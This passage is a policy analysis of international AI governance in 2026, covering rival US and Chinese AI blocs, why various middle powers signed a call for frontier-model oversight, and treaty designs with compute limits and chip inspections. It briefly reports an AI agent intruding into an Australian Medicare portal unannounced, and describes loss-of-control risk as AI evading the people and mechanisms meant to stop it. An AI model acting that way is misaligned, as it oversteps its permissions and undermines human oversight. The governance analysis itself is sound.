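Martina's report was mainly about a State Department draft that would force countries to choose. Its drafters addressed it to the signatories of a June statement on AI cooperation, a larger group than Pax Silica that also includes Bahrain. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," they wrote. They called Pax Silica a commitment incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways".

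The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when or in what form the State Department would send it. The department declined to comment. The threat may never have reached its targets, so it is weak evidence of American policy, but Kazakhstan could still read about it in the press.

The drafters did not name China, and Brookings points out that their wording is broad enough to cover projects that don't involve it, such as a shared AI programme among Europe, Japan and South Korea. The wording could perhaps also cover an international institution that tests frontier models. Such an institution would not duplicate anything in Pax Silica, but its expectations might well conflict with Washington's, since Trump rejects global governance of AI.

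If so, many members would have a problem. Eight of the 20 countries that first signed the September call, including Norway and Finland, belong to Pax Silica, as does the European Union. The draft is at least five weeks older than the call, so it cannot have been written with the call in mind. Washington has not publicly told any of the eight to choose between the call and Pax Silica.

### Kazakhstan joins all three

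Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in late June and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. In September President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed the Norwegian and Finnish call. Among the WAICO founders named in the press, only Kazakhstan is on the call's first list of signatories.

*Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary by Assel Bitabar for the London defence think tank RUSI, gives the fullest explanation. Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government wants AI to become an export industry, but the country cannot supply the technology itself. Both national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan was waiting for an American export licence. The two main Kazakh-language models build on models published by Meta.

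The largest project is a cluster of data centres at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining town, with the American developer Firebird as a partner. The government says the site will have 100,000 advanced chips and cost $10 billion, and plans to have 186 megawatts running in 2027. China also supplies parts of the system.

Madiyev gave different reasons for joining the two initiatives. He said Pax Silica would bring investment and technology transfer, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*. In Kazpravda.kz's *Казахстан присоединяется к инициативе Pax Silica для развития AI-инфраструктуры*, he said the country wanted to be more than a supplier of raw materials, though American officials had welcomed Kazakhstan largely for its minerals and its position on the route between China and Europe. He described WAICO as a chance to help shape international rules. The Astana Times'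 *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan offered to host the organisation's first meeting and a regional office.

A desire for access to AI technology explains most of this. It explains the September call less well, because signing it brought no chips. There is also little sign that the government fears runaway AI. The Astana Times lists cybersecurity, deepfakes and digital fraud as the dangers on which Tokayev wants cooperation.

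There is more evidence of a fear of dependence. President Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that no country should "remain only a consumer" of AI. Kazakhstan lies between Russia and China, sells oil to the West, and has tried since independence not to align with any bloc. A UN institution that checked American and Chinese developers by the same rules would suit Kazakhstan, which could support it without taking sides.

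Kazakhstan's nuclear history may also have made signing easier. The country inherited more than 1,000 Soviet warheads in 1991, gave them up and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It now hosts an IAEA reserve of reactor fuel for countries that cannot buy it elsewhere. Tokayev served as secretary-general of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the successor to the body where the eight non-aligned states made their offer in 1962. He has seen first-hand how a state without nuclear weapons can gain standing from an inspection regime.

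Still, Kazakhstan's record looks like that of a government that joins any initiative it can. Of the three, it had the least to lose from the call, since it has no frontier developer to expose. Belonging to both groups was a bigger risk, because Washington can withhold the chips for Ekibastuz. Two months after the report about the draft letter, Bitabar still described Kazakhstan as a member of both. If it left WAICO within weeks of coming under real pressure, it probably values the chips more than a say in the rules.

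### Why the UAE and Bahrain signed

Within days of the June suspension, Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, gave Axios two interviews that help explain why his government signed. In *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), he described the goal as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". He then said in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that trusted partners should have a part in decisions on technology controls, so that everyone applied similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

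Sharaf was complaining about how Washington makes its rules. He did not object to controls as such or mention AI escaping human control. The September call is for an institution that sets standards, and a government that dislikes having standards imposed on it would naturally want to join. The UAE's motive is therefore closer to access, with some dominance as well.

New checks would also have burdened the UAE less than they would most countries. In the worked example at the start, State C opposed a verified limit because it gained 1 from it and lost 3. Suppose State C's export licences already oblige it to track its chips and admit auditors, so that it would lose only 0.5 from a treaty. State C would then come out ahead by 0.5 and might sign, though it feared AI no more than before. The figures are invented, and the UAE's licence conditions would cover only part of what a treaty required,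 but existing checks can make a government look keener on verification than it is.

The Emirati government has made a similar bargain before. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, it promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two ways to make material for a bomb. It also accepted wider IAEA inspections. In return it got American nuclear cooperation, and South Korean companies built its power reactors. Officials with that experience are unlikely to see inspection as humiliating.

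There is some evidence that the UAE may have wanted more than chips. Signing carried a small risk of annoying Washington, from which it needs dozens more chip approvals, and MGX, an investor in OpenAI, could lose money if regulators slowed the company down. But the UAE signed before Trump denounced global schemes at the UN, so it may not have expected any annoyance.

Bahrain has much smaller AI plans, so access to chips is a weaker explanation for its signature. It was also the only Gulf state to back the Paris Call in November. It holds a seat on the UN Security Council for 2026 and 2027, which gives a small state good reason to associate itself with a subject the Council is discussing. Signing both texts suggests more than politeness, but Bahrain has no frontier developer, and neither text required it to change anything at home.

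### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Neither Saudi Arabia nor Qatar was among the first signatories of the September call. Qatar had joined Pax Silica in January, just before the UAE, and signed the June statement on AI cooperation. The Astana Times also lists Qatar as a founder of WAICO. That is probably a mistake, because Martina and Bitabar identify Kazakhstan as the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO.

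Relations with Washington do not easily explain the difference between Qatar and the UAE, since both host American forces and had joined Pax Silica. Norway and Finland assembled the first list quickly, so a country may be missing only because nobody pressed the right minister in time.

Saudi Arabia has relied more on direct dealings with Washington. The two governments signed an AI partnership in November 2025, as Humain got its chip licence. Saudi Arabia was not among the Pax Silica signatories the State Department had announced by the summer, and news reports do not name it as a founder of WAICO. It was similarly cautious about nuclear commitments, and for years resisted making the promise not to enrich uranium that the UAE had made in 2009.

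Humain's licence already requires it to report to the United States, so an international inspector would reveal little to Washington that it could not already ask for. The inspector would reveal a good deal to everyone else, including Saudi Arabia's neighbours. Saudi Arabia wants to be the region's leading AI power, and it might accept American officials in its data centres but refuse inspectors from a body in which Iran had a vote.

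## Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, allies that divided over the call

Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea all rely on the United States for their defence, but they split over the September call. Mark Carney and Anthony Albanese signed for Canada and Australia on the first day. Japan and South Korea did not sign, and neither is known to have done so by the start of December.

Two years earlier, in May 2024, all four allies signed a ministerial statement at the AI summit in Seoul, along with 23 other governments and the European Union. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, the ministers promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risks and to promote credible outside evaluation of models. They listed systems that evade human oversight among the dangers. The statement covers much of what the September call asked for, and the United States signed it too. Since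 then the US government has changed its position, and Australia is the only one of the four allies that still has the same leader.

The four countries also split differently over three later texts. The Kyoto Vision of October and the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November are both American-led. The first is a statement on using AI in science, and the second commits its signatories to protecting AI supply chains. The Paris Call came out on 9 November.

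| | Canada | Australia | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September call, first day | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kyoto Vision | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Call | Yes | No | No | No |
| San Francisco Declaration | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* wrongly names Japan among the governments behind the Paris Call. Japan stayed out, and its government has explained why.

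### Carney at Davos

On 20 January 2026, eight months before the call, Carney argued at the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers should work together. He said that the old international order had ruptured and that great powers were using tariffs, finance and supply chains to coerce other countries. He warned that middle powers with no say in decisions would be harmed by them. He did not name Donald Trump, who had spent much of the previous year threatening Canada with tariffs and talking of annexing it.

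AI took up one sentence of the speech. Carney said Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the companies that own the largest data centres). This motive is close to a pure fear of domination. Emmanuel Macron made the same complaint at the UN in September, saying that nobody wanted to be a great power's vassal (민, 2026, *美 “AI 국제적 통제 거부” vs EU “위험 관리 나서야*). He proposed that countries pool money and compute to build an advanced open model. Macron had not signed the call and Carney had, so fear of domination doesn't predict very well who signed.

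Carney's spending fits the speech. His government launched its "AI for All" strategy in June and announced an investment of 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in Cohere shortly before the autumn budget. "We are not waiting for the future of AI to be decided somewhere else," he told reporters, according to Global News.

At Davos, Carney also retold Václav Havel's story of a shopkeeper in communist Czechoslovakia who avoids trouble by putting a slogan he doesn't believe in his window. Carney urged countries to take such signs down. By that standard, the texts he signed in September and November should have changed what Canada does, but so far they have changed little. The last Canadian bill to regulate AI lapsed in January 2025. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is voluntary, but it names verification among the areas that urgently need "tangible and immediate results". Global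 News adds that the signatories agreed on early warnings of serious cyber and AI control incidents, and on the need for laws that protect citizens if AI causes large-scale damage. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that they would not work without regulators to follow up. He said anyone who trusted voluntary standards should talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge, the British Columbia town where a mass shooting took place in February 2026. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account months before and had not told the police.

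### Canadian parliamentarians ask for a ban

A group of Canadian MPs and senators wants their government to go much further than anything it has signed. In a statement published by the campaign group ControlAI, they ask Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit the development of superintelligence. They put the danger on a par with nuclear war and call protection from it a national security priority.

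Ronald Reagan made the Russian proverb "trust but verify" famous, and he repeated it to Mikhail Gorbachev when they signed the 1987 treaty that abolished their intermediate-range missiles. Under that treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases, but Canada had no inspectors there. The slogan therefore comes from the kind of regime that a country worried about exclusion should want to avoid.

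The named signatories include three Liberals (all former ministers), four Conservatives, an independent and seven senators. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, which seeks independence for Quebec. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the statement. MPs from opposing parties rarely agree on anything that sounds this drastic, so they are less likely to have signed out of party interest. They also had little to lose, because MPs who sign a campaign statement don't have to negotiate with Washington over it.

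Unlike Carney's position, the statement would restrict Canadian companies. The parliamentarians want protection from superintelligence developed "at home and abroad", so their ban would bind a Canadian laboratory as well as one in California. One would expect this from people motivated by safety, but the ban would also have little effect on Canada, since no Canadian company is near superintelligence. Carney has not promised a ban, and neither the September call nor the Paris Call would prohibit a training run anywhere. The parliamentarians' statement is therefore not evidence that Canada wants one.

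### An agent in a Medicare portal

Australia has experienced the problem more directly than most signatories. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent intruded into a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until about three months later, and a hearing in October addressed the matter.

The dates are approximate, and three months from June is September, so Albanese could have learned of the Medicare intrusion before or after he signed the call on 21 September. If he already knew, it probably influenced him. If not, he signed for the same reasons as the other signatories, who had all read about Hugging Face.

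The delay matters more for verification than the intrusion does. Australian law already requires owners of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, within 12 hours in the most serious cases, but they can only report intrusions they have noticed. When an AI agent gets into somebody else's system, its developer may have the only clear record of what happened. A useful rule would therefore require the developer to notify the government of any country whose systems its agents have entered.

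If Australia passed such a rule with a 72-hour limit, OpenAI would presumably obey it in most cases, because it has Australian customers. But the government would still rely on the company to look for intrusions and recognise them. To check whether the company had missed or left out other intrusions in the same month, Australian officials would need the agents' activity logs, or an outside investigator who had seen them.

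The September call makes governments, not developers, responsible for sharing incident reports. The Paris Call's early warnings are closer to what Australia lacked in June, but Australia did not sign it.

Albanese has been cautious about regulating AI at home. In December 2025 his government dropped a plan for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI and chose to rely on existing laws and a new AI safety institute. It did sign the San Francisco Declaration, which commits signatories to protect technologies whose "theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by hostile actors" would give a military or intelligence advantage, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*. An American company's agent that enters a health portal on its own is not a hostile actor in this sense. Australia has also signed a text about protecting people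 from AI, which is consistent with the declaration and is the only one of the two relevant to Medicare.

### Japan worries about control and keeps its options open

Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister, has described the loss of control of AI more plainly than most of the leaders who signed the call. On 9 November she joined Macron's Paris meeting online and named it, along with cyberattacks, as a new cross-border security challenge. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及 悪用だけでなく、人が止められなくなる危険性も* (2026) explains that in a cyberattack a person uses AI as a tool, whereas an AI out of control keeps running by evading the people and mechanisms meant to stop it.

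Her government then declined to join the Paris Call. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said the next day that Japan was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach. He also said that France had sent notice of the meeting only late the previous week, according to Jiji Press's *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け* (2026). Japanese ministries usually clear such texts among themselves first, and a few days may not have been enough. The short notice can't explain why Japan still had not signed the September call, which had been open for seven weeks by then.

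Takaichi's own remarks were a better clue. She said there were various ways of making frontier AI safe, "including oversight", and that international discussion should balance innovation against risk. She promoted the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary framework that Japan launched when it chaired the G7 in 2023, and said Japan would soon host an AI summit. On 20 October the G7's digital ministers had met online and issued a chair's statement on frontier AI that included a high-level expert group as one option, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). Like Britain and France, Japan had its own process to promote when Norway and Finland asked for signatures.

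Her commitment to the G7 has limits too. Critics in Japan attacked her for missing a video conference of G7 leaders on 2 October.

At home, Japan's government is preparing to test AI models as well as build them. *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), published by the prime minister's office in July, sets out Takaichi's instructions on a second national AI plan. She wanted the state to be able to evaluate high-performance AI, which would mean revising the AI law and strengthening Japan's AI Safety Institute. The plan also calls for a domestic base for developing "physical AI", the models that run robots. Noetra, the project Brookings wants to build on, intends to work in the same field. The emphasis on robots is sensible because Japan has the factories and the machine data, while American companies are further ahead in chatbots.

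Japan is pursuing much of this with the United States. The two governments announced a $1 billion research partnership in June, and Japan became the first foreign partner in the Genesis Mission, Trump's programme for applying AI to science. Eleven joint teams link 12 American national laboratories with 12 Japanese institutions, according to IANS's *US, Japan deepen technology partnership*. In early October they also agreed to promote a "pro-innovation regulatory environment" across the Indo-Pacific. Japan had some reason to hesitate over mandatory testing when it was about to make that commitment.

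### South Korea's memory chips and national models

South Korea is stronger in the AI supply chain than in AI models. Two of its companies, SK hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. An American company, Micron, makes most of the rest. Japan is similarly strong one step earlier in the chain, in silicon wafers and in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits.

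Japan has used these materials against South Korea before. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened export controls on photoresist and two other chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. It did not fully relax them until 2023. South Koreans had therefore learned that a friendly supplier could restrict goods they depended on well before the American order of June 2026.

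High-bandwidth memory could also help with verification, because each processor needs a known number of stacks. Suppose the makers ship 40 million stacks in a year and every new AI processor uses eight. That is enough memory for 5 million processors. If the governments in a treaty declare only 4.2 million new processors, the memory for 800,000 is unaccounted for. Some of it would be in warehouses or have failed testing, and the count would miss memory made in China. The check would not require access to American or Chinese data centres, but SK hynix and Samsung would have to disclose sales that their customers regard as secret, and Nvidia might object.

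South Korea's stated worry is losing access to foreign AI models. Ha Jung-woo, the new vice-chairman of the presidential council on AI strategy, warned on 31 August that controls on the best foreign models could return at any time, and said that South Korea must keep building its own. He also wanted a review of whether the national foundation model project still served its purpose and could narrow the gap with frontier models, according to *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026). The project began in 2025 with five teams competing for state support, and it has strict standards for independence. Naver, one of South Korea's largest internet companies, dropped out at the first evaluation after critics found that its model reused a component from the Chinese company Alibaba.

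By the summer the government had several such projects. *국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분* (이, 2026) describes the confusion caused by separate official labels for national-champion AI, AI for everyone and frontier AI, and by the addition of a specialised cybersecurity model. The cybersecurity model is probably the most useful of them if Washington cuts off foreign access again, since Mythos 5 had no good substitute for this kind of work.

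South Korea did not sign the call, but it has acted on AI safety. It hosted the 2024 summit, and President Lee Jae-myung chaired a Security Council debate on AI in September 2025. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to identify and reduce the risks of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The Act doesn't require outside evaluation, and the government has suspended fines for at least a year. But Canada and Australia, which both signed, have no comparable law.

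### The Kyoto Vision

The United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science at a forum in Japan in early October. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, led the effort. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* reports that ministers promised to widen researchers' access to AI tools, data and computing, develop new ways of funding science, and increase support for young scientists. The article does not mention testing, incident reporting or verification.

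Trump told the UN in September that his government would call AI "super intelligence" from then on, as 민 reported. The ministers in Kyoto were therefore endorsing AI in general, not the systems far beyond human ability that the Canadian parliamentarians want to ban, although a quick reader of the two texts could easily think otherwise.

Japan and South Korea endorsed the Kyoto Vision, and Canada and Australia did not. Germany, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates backed both the Kyoto Vision and the September call, so countries do not divide cleanly into an American camp and an oversight camp. Those four governments evidently saw no conflict between helping scientists use AI and asking outsiders to test it. Absence from the Kyoto Vision does not mean much either, since India and France were also missing. Japan's endorsement shows little beyond courtesy as host and an interest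 in research money.

### Explanations for the split

Security dependence could explain how these four allies divided, but it does not fit Estonia and Latvia. Japan and South Korea each host tens of thousands of American troops and have China and North Korea as neighbours, whereas Canada and Australia have oceans or friendly countries on most sides. Japan and South Korea would therefore lose most by annoying Washington. Estonia and Latvia border Russia and depend on American protection at least as much, yet they signed on the first day. Washington had also not threatened anyone over the call. The State Department's draft letter against joining rival AI groups was intended for countries including Australia as well as Japan and South Korea, according to 박 (2026), *美, 한국 등 35개국에 "中 AI 진영과 양다리 안돼*.

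Industrial interests explain the division no better. The September call does not limit computation. Seoul would have good reason to resist such a limit, because it would hurt companies that sell memory for AI processors, but testing a model before release might even require a few more chips. The Netherlands signed both the September call and the Paris Call, although it is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Canada also signed both while putting public money into Cohere, which signed in Paris alongside its government.

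Recent harm is a plausible reason why Australia joined the call, though there is doubt about the dates, and Tumbler Ridge may have made Canadians more inclined to distrust voluntary rules. However, Japan stayed out even though its government also describes AI-assisted cyberattacks as an urgent problem.

That leaves domestic politics and diplomatic habit, which explain Canada and Japan reasonably well. Carney won office in 2025 by promising to stand up to Trump, and after the tariffs he had less American goodwill to protect than Takaichi did. Takaichi also had a Japanese framework to defend and needed countries to attend her summit. South Korea is the hardest to explain, because its government has given no clear public reason for not signing and its own law would suggest signing. The government had promised voters world-class AI and may have thought the call a distraction, or nobody may have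 pressed it to sign.

Four countries are too few to decide between these explanations. If each explanation had nothing to do with the outcome and matched each country with the odds of a coin toss, any one of them would still fit all four countries one time in 16. At least one of four such explanations would fit all four countries about 23 per cent of the time, and at least one of eight would do so about 40 per cent of the time. The real factors are also correlated, since countries close to China tend to host American troops and make chips.

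The list of signatories also depends on whom Støre and Stubb approached. Støre texted Carney, but a leader who wasn't contacted would have had to volunteer. An outsider can't tell whether a government that didn't sign had refused or had never been asked. The four governments would reveal more about their motives if somebody asked them for something they would be reluctant to give, such as Samsung's order books, the activity logs of an agent used by an Australian bank, or a visit to Cohere's training cluster.

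## Treaty designs and the question of who inspects whom

A treaty to control frontier AI would have to open data centres and company records to foreign inspectors, and the main proposals disagree about whose should be opened first. One would have middle powers found their own treaty and press the superpowers to join. Another would put Washington and Beijing in charge. A third would require American and Chinese companies to undergo tests before selling abroad, without requiring anything of either government. Meanwhile, the two governments have started talks with each other, which so far involve no inspection.

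### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

The first design grew out of the "Vassal's Wager", the bet that a friendly superpower will win the race to superintelligence. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* sets out conditions for success that must all hold, so their probabilities multiply. If a government gave its patron a 50 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence first, an 80 per cent chance of keeping control of the system, an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a ruinous war and a 70 per cent chance of respecting its ally's independence afterwards, the wager would have about a 22 per cent chance of succeeding. These figures are invented, and a more trusting government could easily arrive at 50 per cent, but it could do little to make any of the conditions more likely.

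The same team's sequel, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, argues that most middle powers should therefore try to stop every state, including their own patron, from developing superintelligence. One reason it gives is that a superintelligence outside human control would threaten everyone, including allies of the state that built it. The other is that a state with fully automated AI research would keep extending its lead, so the race would not settle into a stable balance as the nuclear arms race did.

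Chatham House is more relaxed about alliance. It calls the United Arab Emirates, which bargained for its access to American models, "a valued partner, not a vassal state". That is a fair description of 2026, but the treaty proposal is concerned with what a patron will do once it needs nothing from its allies. Forethought, which recommends helping the Americans, suggests that superintelligence could leave the United States producing about 99 per cent of world output, with middle powers "left in the dust" by default. The two camps largely agree about the danger of American dominance but disagree about whether a promise Washington made before superintelligence would still hold afterwards.

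The coalition treaty would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Until then no signatory would have to impose penalties, so governments could sign early with less risk of provoking Washington or Beijing. No single country could block the treaty by staying out, whereas the nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force after thirty years because all 44 states it names must ratify it first.

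The population condition is harder to meet than the economic one. The European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce about 30 per cent of the world's GDP but have only about 9 per cent of its people. They would need roughly 900 million more people, which means adding either India or countries with about as many people as Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico combined. The 20 countries that signed the September call would meet neither condition, with about 15 per cent of GDP and 6 per cent of population.

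India would be an awkward state to depend on. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a study of South Korea, Singapore and India, argues that these "swing states" gain influence by delaying, hedging and aligning selectively. A treaty whose penalties escalate to a full embargo would leave them little room to do so.

Once the treaty was active, its members would stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members and would restrict imports of AI services from them. States that continued dangerous research would face escalating penalties, from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. The treaty would set out in advance which penalty follows which breach, and all members would impose it together so that the target could not single out whoever acted first. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent threat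 equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

For inspections, the treaty would rely on a separate verification framework. The suggested one is Articles IV to IX of a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence. Only participants would admit inspectors, so in the early years Canada and Germany could count each other's chips but could not inspect the American and Chinese training runs that worried them both. Evidence about those runs would have to come from customs records, satellites, spies and whistleblowers. The coalition would therefore have the weakest evidence about the states it was most likely to penalise.

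### Chips, memory and markets against retaliation

The middle-power coalition could succeed only if its members could hurt the United States or China enough to make either country change its policies, which no middle power can do alone. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, a policy adviser said "nothing would happen" if Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

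Middle powers have more leverage together. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea withheld their chip-printing machines, photoresist and memory, production of new AI processors would slow and might eventually stop. Existing chips would keep running, and factories could use the printing machines they already own for some time. The United States and China could keep training large models in the meantime, and could probably build their own supply chains within a handful of years.

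TSMC's factories give Taiwan the most powerful lever. But Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese attack, so it is probably the least likely government to use that lever against Washington.

Washington could respond with export controls of its own. ASML's most advanced machines contain light sources from its San Diego subsidiary. In November 2026 the Commerce Department increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A similar rule could cut off a coalition's members. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

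China can also retaliate quickly. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. Beijing stopped exports from the company's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned within weeks that they were running short of parts.

The authors expect the coalition to spread such costs among all its members. If American measures cost the Netherlands $50 billion a year, the loss would be about 4 per cent of Dutch GDP, but only about 0.14 per cent of the combined GDP of a coalition with 30 per cent of world GDP. Penalising ASML's customers together doesn't by itself compensate ASML, however, so the other members would have to send money, open their markets or retaliate on the Netherlands' behalf.

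Hindustan Times' *This moment in history & role of middle powers* describes a possible model in which members promise a joint response to tariff pressure, much as NATO members promise to defend one another. According to the article, middle powers are probably too diverse to share enough interests for most kinds of cooperation, and would probably find it easier to strengthen existing institutions than to build new ones, which Washington and Beijing could undermine.

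Washington could break up the coalition one member at a time, offering chips to the first to leave and raising tariffs on the next. When a critic made this point in an online discussion, one of the treaty's authors agreed and said there had not been time to address it in the first version. The author suggested very heavy penalties for defecting, and argued that members would need a deep conviction that superintelligence was dangerous. Leaders who thought that even the best outcome was absorption into an American-dominated world would be hard to tempt, but those with more superficial motives might give way easily.

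The point about conviction is more persuasive than the one about penalties, because heavy penalties for leaving would also discourage governments from joining. Sweden, West Germany and Italy insisted on a right to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though they had far less to fear from it.

The authors also rely on the coalition growing. Each new member would make trade with the coalition more valuable and exclusion more costly. Eventually each superpower could badly damage the other by joining, and the last holdout would be isolated from the rest of the world. This might work if a superpower cared about ordinary trade and thought superintelligence was still distant. But the authors concede that a government that believed it was close to total victory might accept even complete isolation, and more extreme measures would then probably be necessary.

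The case for self-defence is legally weak, and acting on it would be dangerous. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and a coalition can't create a wider right against states that never agreed to it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favourable to deterrence, which it says might prevent a race. But it warns that data centres may become too secure for covert sabotage, leaving missiles as the remaining option and risking nuclear escalation. Most middle powers have no nuclear weapons, so they would be threatening a much stronger opponent with a war they could not win.

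### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI, assumes that the United States and China are already convinced, which is the outcome the coalition hopes for. The two countries would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, until researchers could show that they knew how to build a superintelligence safely.

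The draft would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. MIRI's *Summary* adds a limit of 10^23 operations on post-training, the further training of an existing model.

These limits are low by current standards. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Among open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. People could keep using existing models, but French and Canadian developers probably couldn't train successors to their best ones. American and Chinese companies would face the same ban, but they already have stronger models in use, so the ban would preserve their lead. Indian officials fear this kind of lasting gap.

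Enforcement would depend on controlling chips. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, mandatory reports and whistleblowers, and officials would track new chips as they left the factories. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities and hospitals as well as large companies.

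A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. If each H100 performed 5×10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the approval rule fairly soon, but a prohibited run would require either many hidden clusters or years of computing.

At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. They would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, and whether permitted training used only approved methods. MIRI hopes tamper-resistant devices on the chips would later reduce the need for people on site.

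The treaty would also restrict research, because a limit on computation weakens as methods improve. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations five years from now would achieve what takes about 2.4×10^26 today, which is more than California's threshold for a frontier model. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence on the people with the necessary skills. MIRI estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of such people.

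*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that states are unlikely to accept so much monitoring and that better algorithms will probably make superintelligence possible on widely accessible hardware in the long run. It suggests that channelling AI development may be more feasible than restricting it. MIRI agrees that a treaty without research limits would eventually fail, so the dispute is mainly about whether governments could police research well enough and for long enough.

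### What the other members would see and decide

The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council, which would act by unanimous consensus to set policies and budgets and approve challenge inspections. On that wording, either country could block a challenge inspection. Each could still rely on its own intelligence, which the agreement expressly supports. Other parties to the treaty could gather intelligence too, but a country like Kenya would in practice learn mostly what the United States, China or the treaty's technical body passed on.

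Other states would have to accept inspectors and the limits on chips and research. In return they would get a lower risk of catastrophe, and possibly security guarantees and access to computing for permitted uses. If they refused, the leaders could withhold chips, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt a forbidden project. Under the draft, the council could expand, and it might take in states with significant power or specific leverage over AI, such as the Netherlands or South Korea. But MIRI wants few parties to have a say in changing the treaty, so that it can adapt quickly.

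MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that rival states would cooperate despite the sacrifices if they thought superintelligence as serious a threat as the Nazis. It cites the Western Allies and the Soviet Union, who put aside their differences in the Second World War. But the Soviet Union joined that alliance only after Germany invaded it, and this treaty has to be in place before a disaster. Smaller states may also remember that Poles fought on the Allied side from the first day of the war, yet the three leading powers settled Poland's eastern border at Yalta in 1945 with no Polish government present.

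*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, outlines a design that gives some middle powers more influence. The United States, China and any other country with advanced chip factories would negotiate the agreement, so South Korea would take part from the start. Chips would report their use to their owners and directly to an international agency. The agency would agree limits on computation with the signatories and could later lower them. Kenya would still be joining a treaty that others had written, but the chips' reports would go to an agency that neither superpower ran alone.

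MIRI accepts that the political will for its treaty does not exist. It proposes to start in stages, with measures that build confidence and make AI programmes more transparent.

### Tests as the price of entry

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that companies should have to meet common safety requirements, including tests before release and independent audits, to sell their models in the combined markets of several middle powers. The plan would not need the American or Chinese government's agreement. PYMNTS, which summarises the plan, lists India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union as countries with enough collective weight to influence the companies.

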